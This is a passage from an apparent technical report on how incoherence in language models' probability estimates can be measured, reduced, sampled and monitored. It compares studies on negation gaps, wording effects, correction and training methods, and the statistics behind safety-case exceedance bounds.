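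These results fall far short of the publisher's claim in the first section, which allowed an incoherence level above 0.05 in at most 1 per cent of decisions. Qwen's stated probabilities had the lowest share of pairs above that level, at 11.9 per cent, while its first-token probabilities exceeded it in 66.5 per cent. Testing negation pairs also misses some of the incoherence. When Li and colleagues added up Jev's credences in the three labels of an item, the total averaged 1.14, which implies a level of at least 0.047, compared with 0.032 for the negation pairs.

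Potash compared the direct and assembled answers of seven recent models, as described in the previous section, using questions that depend on something hidden, such as which fault a pump has. Across 90 items, the mean difference between the two answers was smallest for GPT-6.1 Sol, at 0.08 in log-odds (1.5 percentage points in probability), and largest for Claude Haiku 5.5, at 0.37 (6.1 points). For Claude Opus 5.5, it was 0.12 (1.9 points).

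If this difference is g, the incoherence level is between g/3 and g. It is at most g because changing the direct answer by g restores coherence. If every answer may move by at most δ, the direct answer can close δ of the difference, the probabilities of the hidden states another δ, and the conditional answers a third δ, so δ must be at least g/3 to close all of it. Both limits assume that the model's probabilities for the hidden states add up to 1, which was nearly true of all seven models.

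| Test | Model | Reported mean | Mean incoherence level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 events about a share's return (Andrews and Sarkar) | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| | Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.199 | 0.199 |
| Statement and negation (Li and colleagues) | Jev | 0.064 | 0.032 |
| | Qwen3.8-27B, stated | 0.122 | 0.061 |
| | Qwen3.8-27B, first token | 0.293 | 0.147 |
| Three labels, one of which applies (Li and colleagues) | Jev | 0.141 | At least 0.047 |
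| | Qwen3.8-27B, first token | 0.319 | At least 0.106 |
| Direct and assembled answers (Potash) | GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.5 points | About 0.005 to 0.015 |
| | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.1 points | About 0.020 to 0.061 |

With a common scale, we can compare each result with a tolerance, but we can't rank models across tests because the questions and event sets differ. For example, GPT-OSS-120B might do much worse than Jev on medical passages.

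Other testers have obtained different figures for Jev. Li and colleagues describe an audit called Jevify, which used 4,749 families of related questions and found a guaranteed loss of 0.081 for Jev and 0.141 to 0.205 for open models not tuned for the task. This ranking matches Li and colleagues' own results, but we can't add the losses to the table unless we know how the audit sized its bets. A second audit, in which Jev sorted texts by topic, found a negation gap of only 0.016, no larger than the change caused by rewording a question. Li and colleagues also cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's credences in a statement and its negation added up to almost exactly 1. The size of the contradictions therefore depends heavily on the model and the task.

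Measuring incoherence is cheap. The 3,360 queries to Jev cost less than 8 US cents in total, and Potash paid between about $1 and $70 per model. A developer would find it hard to argue that testing the deployed system itself costs too much.

### Where they are largest

More logical links between questions produced more incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight questions, four about one share and four about two shares jointly. In the linked sets, the joint events divided one of the single events into parts, so their credences should add up to the credence in that event. In the other sets, each joint event belonged to a different single event, so no such sum applied. Incoherence was 0.001 higher on average in the linked sets. In a similar test with one share on two days, the difference was 0.002, as large as the model's average incoherence in the basic test. A test on isolated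 questions therefore understates the incoherence of a system that combines its answers.

Contradictions also tend to be larger where the model is unsure. Jev's average negation gap was 0.142 (an incoherence level of 0.071) when its credence in the statement was between 0.3 and 0.7, but 0.018 (an incoherence level of 0.009) when the credence was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. The largest contradictions therefore occur where they can change the decisions of a system that acts at a threshold of 0.5, while a system with a threshold of 0.95 is better protected. Qwen's first-token probabilities offered no such protection, with a gap of 0.272 even where the model was most confident.

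Dragonevskiy found an extreme case in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Its answers to negated and reworded questions were almost perfectly coherent on capital cities and people's ages, but the median incoherence level was 0.43 for mountain heights and 0.48 for river lengths, close to the maximum of 0.5. These contradictions were not visible in the median over all the main question types, which was only 0.0001 for Qwen2.5-7B and at most 0.024 for all four models he tested. Before the test, he had decided to abandon the project if that overall median was below 0.05 for every model. He accepted that verdict for the measure he had chosen, and found the large contradictions in a later analysis of separate question types. A reviewer should ask for results by topic and question type, since easy questions can bring any average down.

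In the tests by Potash, the models were nearly coherent on simple items that stated every probability and required only calculation. The mean difference in log-odds was largest for compound claims whose sources the records described in words, such as "almost always correct", where it reached 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5. The difficulty lay in combining several uncertain parts, not in the wording alone, because the same two models scored only 0.08 and 0.11 on pump faults with verbal descriptions.

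Even a calculation can go wrong. One item gave counts of batteries from two production lines and asked how likely a battery would be to keep its capacity if it were charged slowly, whichever line it came from. DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 0.67, the rate among batteries that technicians had charged slowly. But most of those batteries came from one line, which skewed the rate, and the correct answer was 0.605. The model answered every component question correctly, so a test of those questions alone would not have revealed the error.

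### Changes of wording and context

Andrews and Sarkar added a short remark by the user to every question about a share. Most of the seven remarks they tried raised GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence significantly, some about tenfold. The largest increases came from a remark by a user who knew little about forecasting but guessed "around 70%", and from one by a user who felt optimistic. Mentioning a morning coffee also had a significant effect. The guess probably raised incoherence by pulling the model's credences in an event and in its complement both towards 0.7, so that they added up to more than 1.

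Relevant information could also make the answers less coherent. Naming the company raised incoherence slightly, and adding a news headline raised it a lot. A list of how often past returns had fallen in each range made the answers more coherent, but instructions to count those returns and start from the resulting proportions made them much less coherent. A developer who adds a search tool or rewrites the instructions after testing therefore can't assume that the model is still as coherent as it was in the test. Andrews and Sarkar ran these variations only on GPT-OSS-120B, which they had chosen partly because it seemed especially coherent, so the effects on other models may be larger or smaller.

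The answer format also matters. For the same label, Jev's answer to a yes/no question differed by 0.091 on average from its answer to a question that listed all three labels. Qwen3.8-27B's credences in a statement and its negation, which should add up to 1, added up to 0.74 on average with first-token probabilities and 1.05 with stated ones. Dragonevskiy put the same statements to Qwen2.5-7B as yes/no questions in Russian and true/false questions in English. The mean incoherence level between the two was 0.064, but for 13 per cent of the statements it exceeded 0.25, meaning the two credences differed by more than 0.5.

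Some apparent contradictions come from the measuring software. In Dragonevskiy's first run, one answer option was a Cyrillic letter that is also the first token of the Russian word for "true", and this reversed some of the recorded answers. His filter for cases where the expected answers had low probability missed the error. He noticed it only when he compared the formats, and then discarded the run. A safety case therefore needs evidence that the measurement works, separate from the evidence about the model.

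### Noise and persistent incoherence

The remedy for a contradiction depends on whether it persists when somebody asks again in other words. Potash put 60 of his items in three wordings, for instance "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that", to separate persistent incoherence from noise. Two models with the same mean difference turned out to have different problems:

| Model | Mean difference | Rewording noise | Persistent part (95% interval) |
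|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) |

All figures are in log-odds. The last two columns give the typical size of each part as a root mean square. A few large values can push this above the simple mean, as happened with DeepSeek. As the wording changed, GLM's answers mostly varied around coherent values. Gemini's answers varied just as much, but around incoherent values.

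The intervals are wide because only 57 items were usable. Persistent incoherence is clearly present in four models, but the other three may have it too. For Claude Opus 5.5, the estimate is zero, but the data are also compatible with 0.14, which is more than GPT-6.1 Sol's 0.08. These figures also can't be put on the common scale without the probabilities of the individual items, because a persistent part of 0.28 would be about 7 percentage points for answers near 50 per cent but 2.5 points for answers near 90 per cent.

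A fixed correction would not remove the persistent part, because most of it differs from item to item. Where a model did lean one way, the direction depended on the model. Claude Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than its assembled ones, and Gemini's tended to be lower.

Repeating a question word for word reveals much less noise than rewording it. In Andrews and Sarkar's test, GPT-OSS-120B answered 95 per cent of the questions the same way in all five repeats. Li and colleagues estimate that the variation between Jev's repeated answers would give an otherwise coherent model a negation gap of only 0.013, about a fifth of the gap they measured. But in Potash's tests, rewording noise was larger than the persistent part for every model. A developer who finds a model stable by repeating identical prompts has not tested how it responds to users' own wording.

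### Contradiction as a warning of error

A large contradiction often accompanies a wrong answer. Potash knew the correct probability for each item and could compare the size of the contradiction with the size of the error. Within every model, items with a larger difference between the direct and assembled answers also tended to have larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. The average error was two to five times as large on items where the difference exceeded 0.5 in log-odds as on items where it was at most 0.1.

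Part of this link follows from arithmetic. If two answers to the same question differ by 0.5, at least one of them must be off by 0.25 or more. A contradiction therefore proves that there is some error, but answers that agree can still both be wrong by the same amount. Even on the most coherent items, the average error was between 0.21 and 0.41.

A contradiction also doesn't show which answer to trust. When a model's answers disagreed strongly, the assembled one was closer to the truth in 64 per cent of cases for Gemini but only 28 per cent for Claude Haiku. Software could send a case to a person when the answers contradict each other, but a rule for choosing between them would need testing for each model.

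Comparisons between models give less consistent results. Andrews and Sarkar found that models rank nearly the same by coherence as by accuracy, but Paleka and colleagues found that the relationship depends on which coherence check is used. On questions from forecasting websites, models with smaller violations of a rule for conditional probabilities made more accurate forecasts, with a correlation of 0.92. For a check on statements and their negations, the correlation was 0.60 on those questions but −0.36 on questions written from news articles, where the more coherent models were, if anything, less accurate. A developer therefore can't use a good score on the negation check as evidence of accuracy.

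### Asking more, or asking together

Potash found no sign that more reasoning made models more coherent. The two most coherent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, used about 400 and 500 tokens of reasoning per answer. Gemini, GLM and Grok used 9 to 18 times as many and were less coherent. Because the models differ in many other ways, he also compared each model's answers across the three wordings of each question. Answers to the wording that drew more reasoning were neither more nor less coherent. Varying the reasoning setting of a single model would be a more direct test, but he did not do this.

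Averaging several answers helps only against noise. For GPT-OSS-120B, averaging five identical queries brought a modest improvement, as expected when most of the answers are the same. For Jev, averaging two reduced the negation gap from 0.064 to 0.063. Averaging over different wordings should help more, but none of these studies tested it as a remedy. If Potash's estimates are right, averaging over very many wordings would reduce GLM's typical difference from 0.54 to 0.11, but Gemini's only from 0.57 to 0.28. Each additional wording requires another query, which in his tests cost about a quarter of a cent for GPT-6.1 Sol and 3 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

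Asking related questions together had a much larger effect on GPT-OSS-120B, nearly eliminating its incoherence. Pairing each event with its complement also reduced incoherence, but pairing more loosely connected events increased it. Li and colleagues sent Jev all ten questions about an item in a single request and found no effect. Its negation gap stayed at 0.064, and its answers changed no more than they did when the same request was repeated. This may be because GPT-OSS-120B can reason about the questions together and writes its answers in one text, while Jev may evaluate each question separately. That is a guess, since Jev's design isn't public.

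A joint query need not use more compute than separate ones, since the model reads the background only once. But the developer must know in advance which questions belong together. A joint query also improves consistency only among its own answers, and the answers to a second query about the same events may contradict them.

### Calculating or correcting the answers

A developer can prevent some contradictions by calculating one answer from another. In *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, Asher and Bhar (2024) take a model's probability for a sentence and set the probability of its negation to 1 minus that value. They report accuracy gains of 13 and 91 per cent on two sets of inference problems with negation. Similarly, Jev's credences always add to 1 when a single question lists all the labels.

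This works for a system that never uses the other form of the question. It does not show which form gives the better number. Jev's credences in a label still depend on whether the question lists the alternatives, so a system that asks with a list in one place and asks yes or no in another will still get contradictory credences. A reviewer should therefore check every place where the software queries the model before accepting a shorter event set.

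When several answers already exist, software can replace them with the nearest coherent set. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that generates questions related to the original one, puts them all to GPT-4o-mini and adjusts the answers to make them coherent. This made the forecaster more consistent on the checks used in the adjustment, especially negation. It did not reliably improve consistency on other checks, and it did not make the forecaster more accurate.

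The method also doesn't guarantee coherence on the check it uses. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.5 for a question, 0.6 for a rewording and 0.7 for a rewording of that. The forecaster corrects the first answer by comparing it with the second and returns about 0.55. When a user asks the second question, the forecaster compares that answer with the third and returns about 0.65. The two final answers are still 0.1 apart because the forecaster corrected each one against a different question. Repeating the procedure on its own output reduces the problem, but the cost grows quickly. One round with all ten checks takes 49 model calls per question, which costs about 2 US cents with GPT-4o-mini. Four nested rounds would cost about $2,500 per question.

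Correction can also reduce the share of right answers. Dragonevskiy applied it to 206 groups of factual questions put to Qwen2.5-1.5B. For statements and negations, the share of answers on the right side of one half rose from 53 to 61 per cent. For two wordings of the same statement, it fell from 50 to 47 per cent. This doesn't conflict with the theorem in the previous section that some coherent forecast always has a smaller penalty, because the theorem concerns squared error. If a true statement receives 0.6 in one wording and 0.1 in another, averaging gives 0.35 for both. This reduces the total squared error from 0.97 to 0.845 but makes the right answer wrong. A system that acts on a statement only when its probability is above one half would do worse after this correction.

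### Training against a simulated bettor

Dragonevskiy trained models to avoid contradictions instead of correcting their answers afterwards. He trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for 1,000 steps on factual questions. In some runs, he added a penalty equal to the profit that a bettor could guarantee against the model's credences. The bettor could combine bets on a statement and its negation, or on the same statement in two question formats. In a second experiment, he made the penalty smaller and also scored the credences used in the bets for accuracy, by squared error, wherever the truth was known.

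| Training | Runs | Negation, median level | Two formats, mean level | Facts right | Chains right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.237 | 0.097 | 55% | 73% |
| Facts only | 10 | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83% | 94% |
| Facts and bettor | 4 | 0.003 | 0.043 | 79% | 70% |
| Facts, bettor and accuracy score | 10 | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 85% | 91% |

The last column covers questions that need a chain of comparisons, such as who is oldest. Training on facts alone raised accuracy but made the model somewhat more incoherent. This is a reason to repeat a coherence test after any fine-tuning.

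The third row shows the danger of rewarding coherence by itself. Contradictions between a statement and its negation nearly vanished, but two of the four runs collapsed in the ways described in the previous section, and their answers to the chain questions were no better than chance. In another run, the model became coherent and stayed accurate, answering 98 per cent of the chain questions correctly, but the negation figure alone would not have distinguished this run from the two that collapsed.

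Scoring the credences for accuracy mostly prevented the collapse. In the second experiment, 8 of 10 runs passed Dragonevskiy's test for stability, and one of the two failures missed the required accuracy by one percentage point. Four more runs combined the first experiment's heavier penalty with the accuracy score. Accuracy on the chain questions was 95 per cent in these runs, so the second experiment's lighter penalty can't be the main reason for the improvement.

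He then removed the bettor and kept the accuracy score, to see which of the two had caused the improvement. The median level for negation fell to 0.118, so the score accounts for some of it. Between formats, the mean level was 0.137, no better than after training on facts alone, so the greater agreement between formats came from the bettor. Even with the bettor, the mean level of 0.041 is only slightly below a tolerance of 0.05.

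The results only partly carried over to other models. With the same settings, one of four runs on Qwen2.5-7B collapsed, getting 51 per cent of the facts right. None of the four exploratory runs with adjusted settings collapsed. On Phi-3.5-mini, a model from another family, the median level for negation fell to practically zero, but the mean fell only from 0.221 to 0.076. The level for a pair can't exceed 0.5, so a mean of 0.076 implies that at least 5 per cent of the pairs were still above 0.05. A safety case that allows 1 per cent would fail despite the low median.

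Wording still mattered after training. When Dragonevskiy replaced the phrase for negation with one not used in training, the trained Phi model's median level rose from almost zero to 0.005. That is far below the comparison model's 0.126, which suggests that the trained model had learned more than how to handle one particular phrase, although Dragonevskiy tested only one new phrase.

Once trained, the model needs no additional queries, so the only extra computation is the training itself, which here meant short runs on small models. It is not yet known whether the method works on the largest models, or on free text without a known logical structure. Dragonevskiy fixed his success criteria in dated files before each experiment but did not deposit them with an independent registry, so nobody outside the project can confirm the dates.

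Models can also appear coherent for the wrong reason without any such training. Qwen2.5-7B's credences were close to 0 or 1 almost everywhere, even for statements about invented people and objects, where a credence of about 0.5 would be appropriate. Such extreme credences pass many checks automatically, which accounts for part of the low median reported above. SmolLM3-3B, from a different developer, was clearly less confident about invented content than about real facts. A developer can include statements about invented things in a coherence test to detect this problem. If a model is certain about them, its low incoherence level is not good evidence that its beliefs are consistent.

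## Sampling and monitoring: from test results to a claim about operation

A coherence test covers decisions a system has already made, but a safety case must make a claim about the system's future decisions. Statistical inference from the test results can support that claim if it has a suitable form and several assumptions hold.

### Averages and exceedance rates

Suppose two models have the same average incoherence level of 0.02. Model A's level is 0.02 in every decision, while Model B's is 0 in 95 decisions out of 100 and 0.4 in the other five. The last column applies the loss bound from the theory section to the hospital example used there.

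| Model | Average level | Highest level | Exceedance rate at ε = 0.05 | Largest loss in one hospital decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0% | About £40,000 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.4 | 5% | About £800,000 |

The average level is still useful when every decision has the same stakes. The loss bound is proportional to the level, so the average level then limits the average loss. For the help desk, that limit is 0.02 × £8 = £0.16 per reply with either model, which may be all that a firm sending thousands of replies a day needs. The hospital needs more than a limit on the average loss, because one bad decision can kill a patient.

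An average also limits the exceedance rate, but only loosely. The rate can't be higher than the average divided by ε, because the exceedances alone would then make the average larger than it is. An average of 0.02 therefore allows a rate of up to 40 per cent at ε = 0.05. Supporting the publisher's 1 per cent this way would take an average of 0.0005 or less, about a quarter of what Andrews and Sarkar measured for their most coherent model. Counting the exceedances is much more efficient.

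### What a count supports

If the exceedance rate is q and the decisions are independent, the probability of finding no exceedance in n decisions is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

> q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 3,000 decisions produce no exceedances, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the exceedance rate is 0.0998 per cent. At any higher rate, a test of this size would show no exceedances less than one time in twenty. The rule of three approximates the bound by dividing 3, which is roughly −log(0.05), by the number of decisions. Supporting the publisher's claim of at most 1 per cent at the same confidence level takes 299 decisions without an exceedance.

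When the test finds exceedances, the exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) bound is the exceedance rate at which the test would find that many or fewer only 5 per cent of the time.

| Exceedances in 3,000 decisions | Observed rate | 95% upper bound on q | Decisions needed to bound q at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% | 2,995 |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% | About 4,740 |
| 2 | 0.07% | 0.21% | About 6,290 |
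| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% | About 7,750 |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.56% | About 16,960 |

A claim of 0.1 per cent fails after a single exceedance in 3,000 decisions, whereas the publisher's claim of 1 per cent would still hold after 20. Both results use one-sided bounds. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses two-sided bounds, which give 0.12 per cent for a test of 3,000 decisions with no exceedances. A safety case should therefore state which version it uses.

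The table assumes that the developer chose the sample size in advance. Suppose the publisher's developer plans to test 299 decisions, finds one exceedance and extends the test to 473, the size at which one exceedance still supports a limit of 1 per cent. If the true rate is exactly 1 per cent, the first test wrongly passes with a probability of 5.0 per cent, and the extension adds another 2.6 percentage points. This reduces the confidence from 95 per cent to about 92.4 per cent, and every further extension reduces it again.

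A developer who wants to keep checking the results during testing needs a different method. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses one that works like a bet. In a simplified version for a fixed rate, to show that q is below 0.1 per cent, the tester starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1.0005 for each clean decision and by 0.5005 for each exceedance. If q is 0.1 per cent or more, the score doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in twenty. The tester can therefore stop as soon as the score reaches 20. This takes about 6,000 clean decisions, twice as many as a test of fixed size, and each exceedance adds about 1,400.

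Their full method bounds the probability of a kind of failure that testers haven't yet seen. They focus on new kinds because they think developers can often fix or plan for known ones. For coherence, a new kind might be a contradiction between answers given in two units of measurement, found after months of tests on negation. The bound applies only to the system that was tested, so it doesn't cover new contradictions that a fix introduces.

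### Decisions that resemble one another

Three thousand decisions count as 3,000 separate pieces of evidence only if they are independent. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, gives an example from 456 recorded runs of a customer-service agent for a telecoms company. The agent never broke a rule limiting it to one software tool call per message. If the runs were independent, the upper bound on its violation rate would be 0.66 per cent. But the runs came from 114 tasks with four attempts each, and an agent that obeys a rule once on a task will probably obey it again on the same task. Treating the tasks as the independent units raises the bound to 2.6 per cent.

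The same problem would arise if the publisher drew its 3,000 decisions from 300 leaflets with ten claims each. Statisticians often divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of decisions in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. With ρ = 0.2, the 3,000 decisions count as about 1,070 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1 to 0.28 per cent. With ρ = 1, they count as 300, and the bound is 1 per cent. A test with no exceedances cannot be used to estimate ρ, so it is more cautious to count leaflets than decisions. Counting leaflets is also justified because, if the developer picks one claim at random from each, the result is 300 independent decisions without an exceedance.

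Andrews and Sarkar's data are also clustered. Six of their 100 stock-days had a level of at least 0.01, which would give an upper bound of 11.5 per cent if the stock-days were independent. But they drew two stocks on each of 50 dates, and news on a given day can affect both, so they computed their own confidence intervals by date.

### Assumptions that carry the inference

The calculation assumes that the developer samples test questions from the same distribution as the questions the model will receive in operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, require the same for conventional software and add that tests in one environment could not predict a program's reliability in another. Suppose editors write 5 per cent of the publisher's questions themselves instead of using the standard templates, and 40 per cent of those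 questions produce an exceedance. The true rate is then at least 2 per cent, but a test that uses only the templates could find no exceedances and lead the developer to report 0.1 per cent.

A developer can allow for known differences between the test and operation. If no kind of question is more than three times as common in operation as in the test, the operational rate is at most three times the rate under test conditions, so a bound of 0.1 per cent becomes 0.3 per cent. Li, Hays and colleagues extend their method to such differences. No adjustment can account for a kind of question that the test leaves out. The most convincing sample would be a random selection from a trial run in which the system receives real questions but nobody acts on its answers.

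The developer must not tune the system on the test. If a developer finds three exceedances, rewrites the prompt and runs the same questions again, a clean result shows only that the new prompt handles those questions. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can also introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad fix can make a program. Confidence in the repaired program has to come mainly from a long run without failures after the fix. For a language model, this means testing on a new sample after each change.

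The developer must also fix ε and the event set before seeing the results. Suppose a model's exceedance rate is 1 per cent on each of ten topics, and a developer tests 300 decisions per topic, then includes in the claim only the topics with no exceedances. Each topic has a 5 per cent chance of showing none, but the chance that at least one topic does is about 40 per cent. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) gives a standard correction for M simultaneous bounds, which replaces −log(0.05)/n with log(M/0.05)/n. For a topic with no exceedances, this raises the bound the developer can claim from 1.0 to 1.8 per cent.

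Finally, the system has to stay the same. Huang defines a deployment as the model, its settings, the prompt, policy documents, tools, permissions and environment, including the users and the mix of tasks. Changing any of these makes a new deployment, and evidence about the old one doesn't carry over without a further argument. One reason for such a strict rule is that remarks as trivial as a mention of coffee have changed a model's coherence in tests. If the developer gets the model from an outside provider, the contract should require notice of updates.

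Even when all four assumptions hold, q is an average over all decisions. If 1 per cent of users write in a style that always makes the model contradict itself, q is 1 per cent overall but 100 per cent for those users. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can undermine a calculation that multiplies rates. If two steps each succeed with probability r, both succeed with probability r² if they are independent, but with probability r if one hidden factor decides both. A developer who relies on two coherence checks in a row therefore can't assume they are independent and multiply their exceedance rates.

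Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues study agents that can attempt a dangerous task repeatedly. In their example, a task has four stages and the agent fails all ten test attempts at each. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, these results support, with 97.5 per cent confidence, a completion probability of at most 1 per cent over up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same bound holds over only 10 attempts. A similar limit applies when a user rephrases a rejected claim until the publisher's software accepts it. If each attempt has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of an exceedance, whatever happened in earlier attempts, 100 attempts have at most a 10 per cent chance of at least one. An ordinary sample doesn't test whether the chance stays that low after earlier rejections, and a user who learns from each rejection may well raise it above 0.1 per cent.

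### How low a rate testing can show

For the hospital, even 0.1 per cent is far too high. An exceedance can cost up to £2 million, so keeping this part of the average loss below £1 per decision requires q to be at most 0.00005 per cent. Showing this takes about 6 million independent drug orders without an exceedance. A hospital with 1,000 orders a day would need more than 16 years to collect them.

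Aviation reached this limit decades ago. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, testers would wait about 10 billion hours on average to see one failure, which is 1.14 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000. Large fleets make such strict requirements reasonable. By Littlewood and Strigini's figures, even at a rate of one failure per billion hours, the probability that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft will have at least one such failure in 30 years is about 0.1.

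Finding and fixing faults doesn't get around the limit. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the mean time to failure of a command and control system rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total test time rose almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so the remaining ones take longer to find, and fixing each one improves reliability less. Contradictions in a language model could follow the same pattern, with negation errors appearing on the first day and contradictions that depend on rare combinations of topic and wording appearing much later.

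Butler and Finelli allow one exception. Testers can establish very low failure rates if a system receives inputs rarely and they can run each one much faster than real time. A system with one input a month and a test time of a tenth of a second would need only 16 days of testing. Language models partly fit this exception because a developer can run many queries at once. Butler and Finelli warn that judging whether each answer is correct takes additional time, but a coherence test avoids most of that work because software can compute the incoherence level.

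The supply of independent claims to test may be a bigger obstacle than money. A bound of one in a billion needs about 3 billion clean decisions, and two queries for each would cost less than $150,000 at the price Li, He and Li paid for Jev. But no publisher has 3 billion independent claims about health, and if another model invents the rest, the sample is no longer drawn from the questions that will arise in operation.

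Despite these limits, *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case. Littlewood and Strigini themselves think that modest reliability targets are often achievable. Exceedance rates of 1 and 0.1 per cent are such targets, and developers can test for them with a few hundred and a few thousand suitable decisions respectively.

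### What the methods of 2026 add

Several recent methods estimate probabilities too small to measure by ordinary sampling, though they deal with harmful text, not incoherence. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activations so that it produces harmful answers more often. They then sample from the altered model and weight each answer to correct for the alteration, which lets them estimate the original model's probability of harmful answers from far fewer samples. Nazeri and colleagues object that such estimates have no guarantee of accuracy.

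Their own method gives a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer, but no upper bound. It explores the possible continuations of an answer token by token, favours those that look likely to become harmful, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones it finds. The total can't exceed the true probability, since any harmful answers the search missed would only add to it. In one test on a small Llama model, 1,000 tokens of ordinary sampling found nothing harmful and could show only that the probability was between 0 and about 5 per cent. With the same number of tokens, the new method proved that it was at least 0.00006 per cent.

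A result like this can refute a claim that a probability is below one in 10 million, but it can't establish that claim in a safety case, which needs an upper bound. Huang makes the same criticism of another estimator, which splits a rare event into stages and multiplies their probabilities. Nazeri and colleagues' method also covers only one fixed prompt at a time, while q depends on the whole mix of questions. These tools are therefore more useful to a reviewer looking for a counterexample than to a developer who needs a bound.

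### Checking coherence in operation

A coherence check needs no correct answers, so a developer can keep running it after release. After the system answers a live question, monitoring software puts the related questions from the event set to the same model, computes the incoherence level and records whether it exceeds ε. The level can change as users ask different questions. Andrews and Sarkar measured mean levels of 0.007 to 0.008 for forecasts of share returns two, five and ten years ahead, over three times the mean for next-day forecasts.

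The publisher's event set has three statements and two templates, so each check needs five queries beyond the one already made. Checking 300 decisions a week takes 1,500 extra queries, which would cost less than $4 at the price Potash paid for GPT-6.1 Sol. The 14-event set that Andrews and Sarkar used needs 13 extra queries per check.

The monitor must query the model in the same way the system does. Putting all the questions in one query would take less compute, but for GPT-OSS-120B this nearly removed the incoherence, so the monitor would report a coherent model while the live system still produced contradictory answers. The monitor must also check the credence the system acted on, because repeating the question may produce a different answer.

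Monitoring also needs a rule for missing answers. In Andrews and Sarkar's main runs, about 1.2 per cent of requests failed at least once, mostly because of rate limits and provider errors, and they repeated those requests. Counting incomplete checks as exceedances is the safe choice, because a monitor that dropped them could discard more cases than the publisher's claim allows as exceedances.

No such monitor can detect answers that are consistently wrong, or contradictions with statements outside the event set. Similarly, in Huang's telecoms data, a simple monitor that he trained to predict failed tasks flagged 161 of 231 failures, but none of the 30 runs in which the agent restored a phone line after its contract had ended. Most of those runs counted as successes, which the monitor was not trained to flag.

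A monitor that samples decisions afterwards also can't stop a bad one. The alternative is a gate, which checks every decision before it takes effect and sends it to a person if the level is above ε. No decision that passes the gate can exceed the tolerance on the chosen event set, so the claim no longer depends on a sample. Huang sets two conditions for such a guarantee: every relevant action must go through the gate, and the values it checks must be the ones the system uses. The publisher would need five extra queries for every decision and enough staff to handle the cases the gate holds back. A gate also creates a new deployment, which needs its own evidence about the delays the gate causes and the staff's decisions.

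Andrews and Sarkar, Paleka and colleagues, Potash and Dragonevskiy all report offline tests, and none describes a deployed system that monitors its own coherence. Some developers may run such a monitor without having published the results.

### When to reopen the safety case

The developer should set the triggers for a review before release. Suppose the publisher checks 300 random decisions a week. If the true rate is at the claimed limit of 1 per cent, it should expect three exceedances a week, and seven or more in only 3.3 per cent of weeks. Seven would therefore be strong evidence in a single test that the rate is above the limit, but as a trigger for weekly checks it would cause a false alarm nearly twice a year. A trigger of eight reduces this to about one false alarm every 87 weeks. If the true rate rose to 3 per cent, this trigger would go off in 68 per cent of weeks, so the publisher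 would usually notice within a fortnight.

Slower changes call for a running total, analysed with a method that allows for repeated looks, such as that of Li, Hays and colleagues. Other events should prompt a review without any statistics: a new model version, an edited prompt, an added tool, or a clear shift in what users ask about. A single contradiction of a kind that the event set doesn't cover should also prompt a review, because it shows that the set is incomplete.

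When a trigger goes off, the developer should stop relying on the claim until a new sample supports it. In the meantime, the software can use a wider safety margin around its threshold or send more decisions to people. If the developer changes the model or the prompt in response, the count of clean decisions restarts at zero.

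## Industrial precedent: tolerable risk and the ALARP argument

Testing can show how often a model's incoherence level exceeds ε, but not whether that is rare enough. In Britain, operators of mines, chemical plants and nuclear power stations answer this kind of question by arguing that a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). They must keep reducing the risk until reducing it further would cost grossly more than it is worth.

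### The origin of the test

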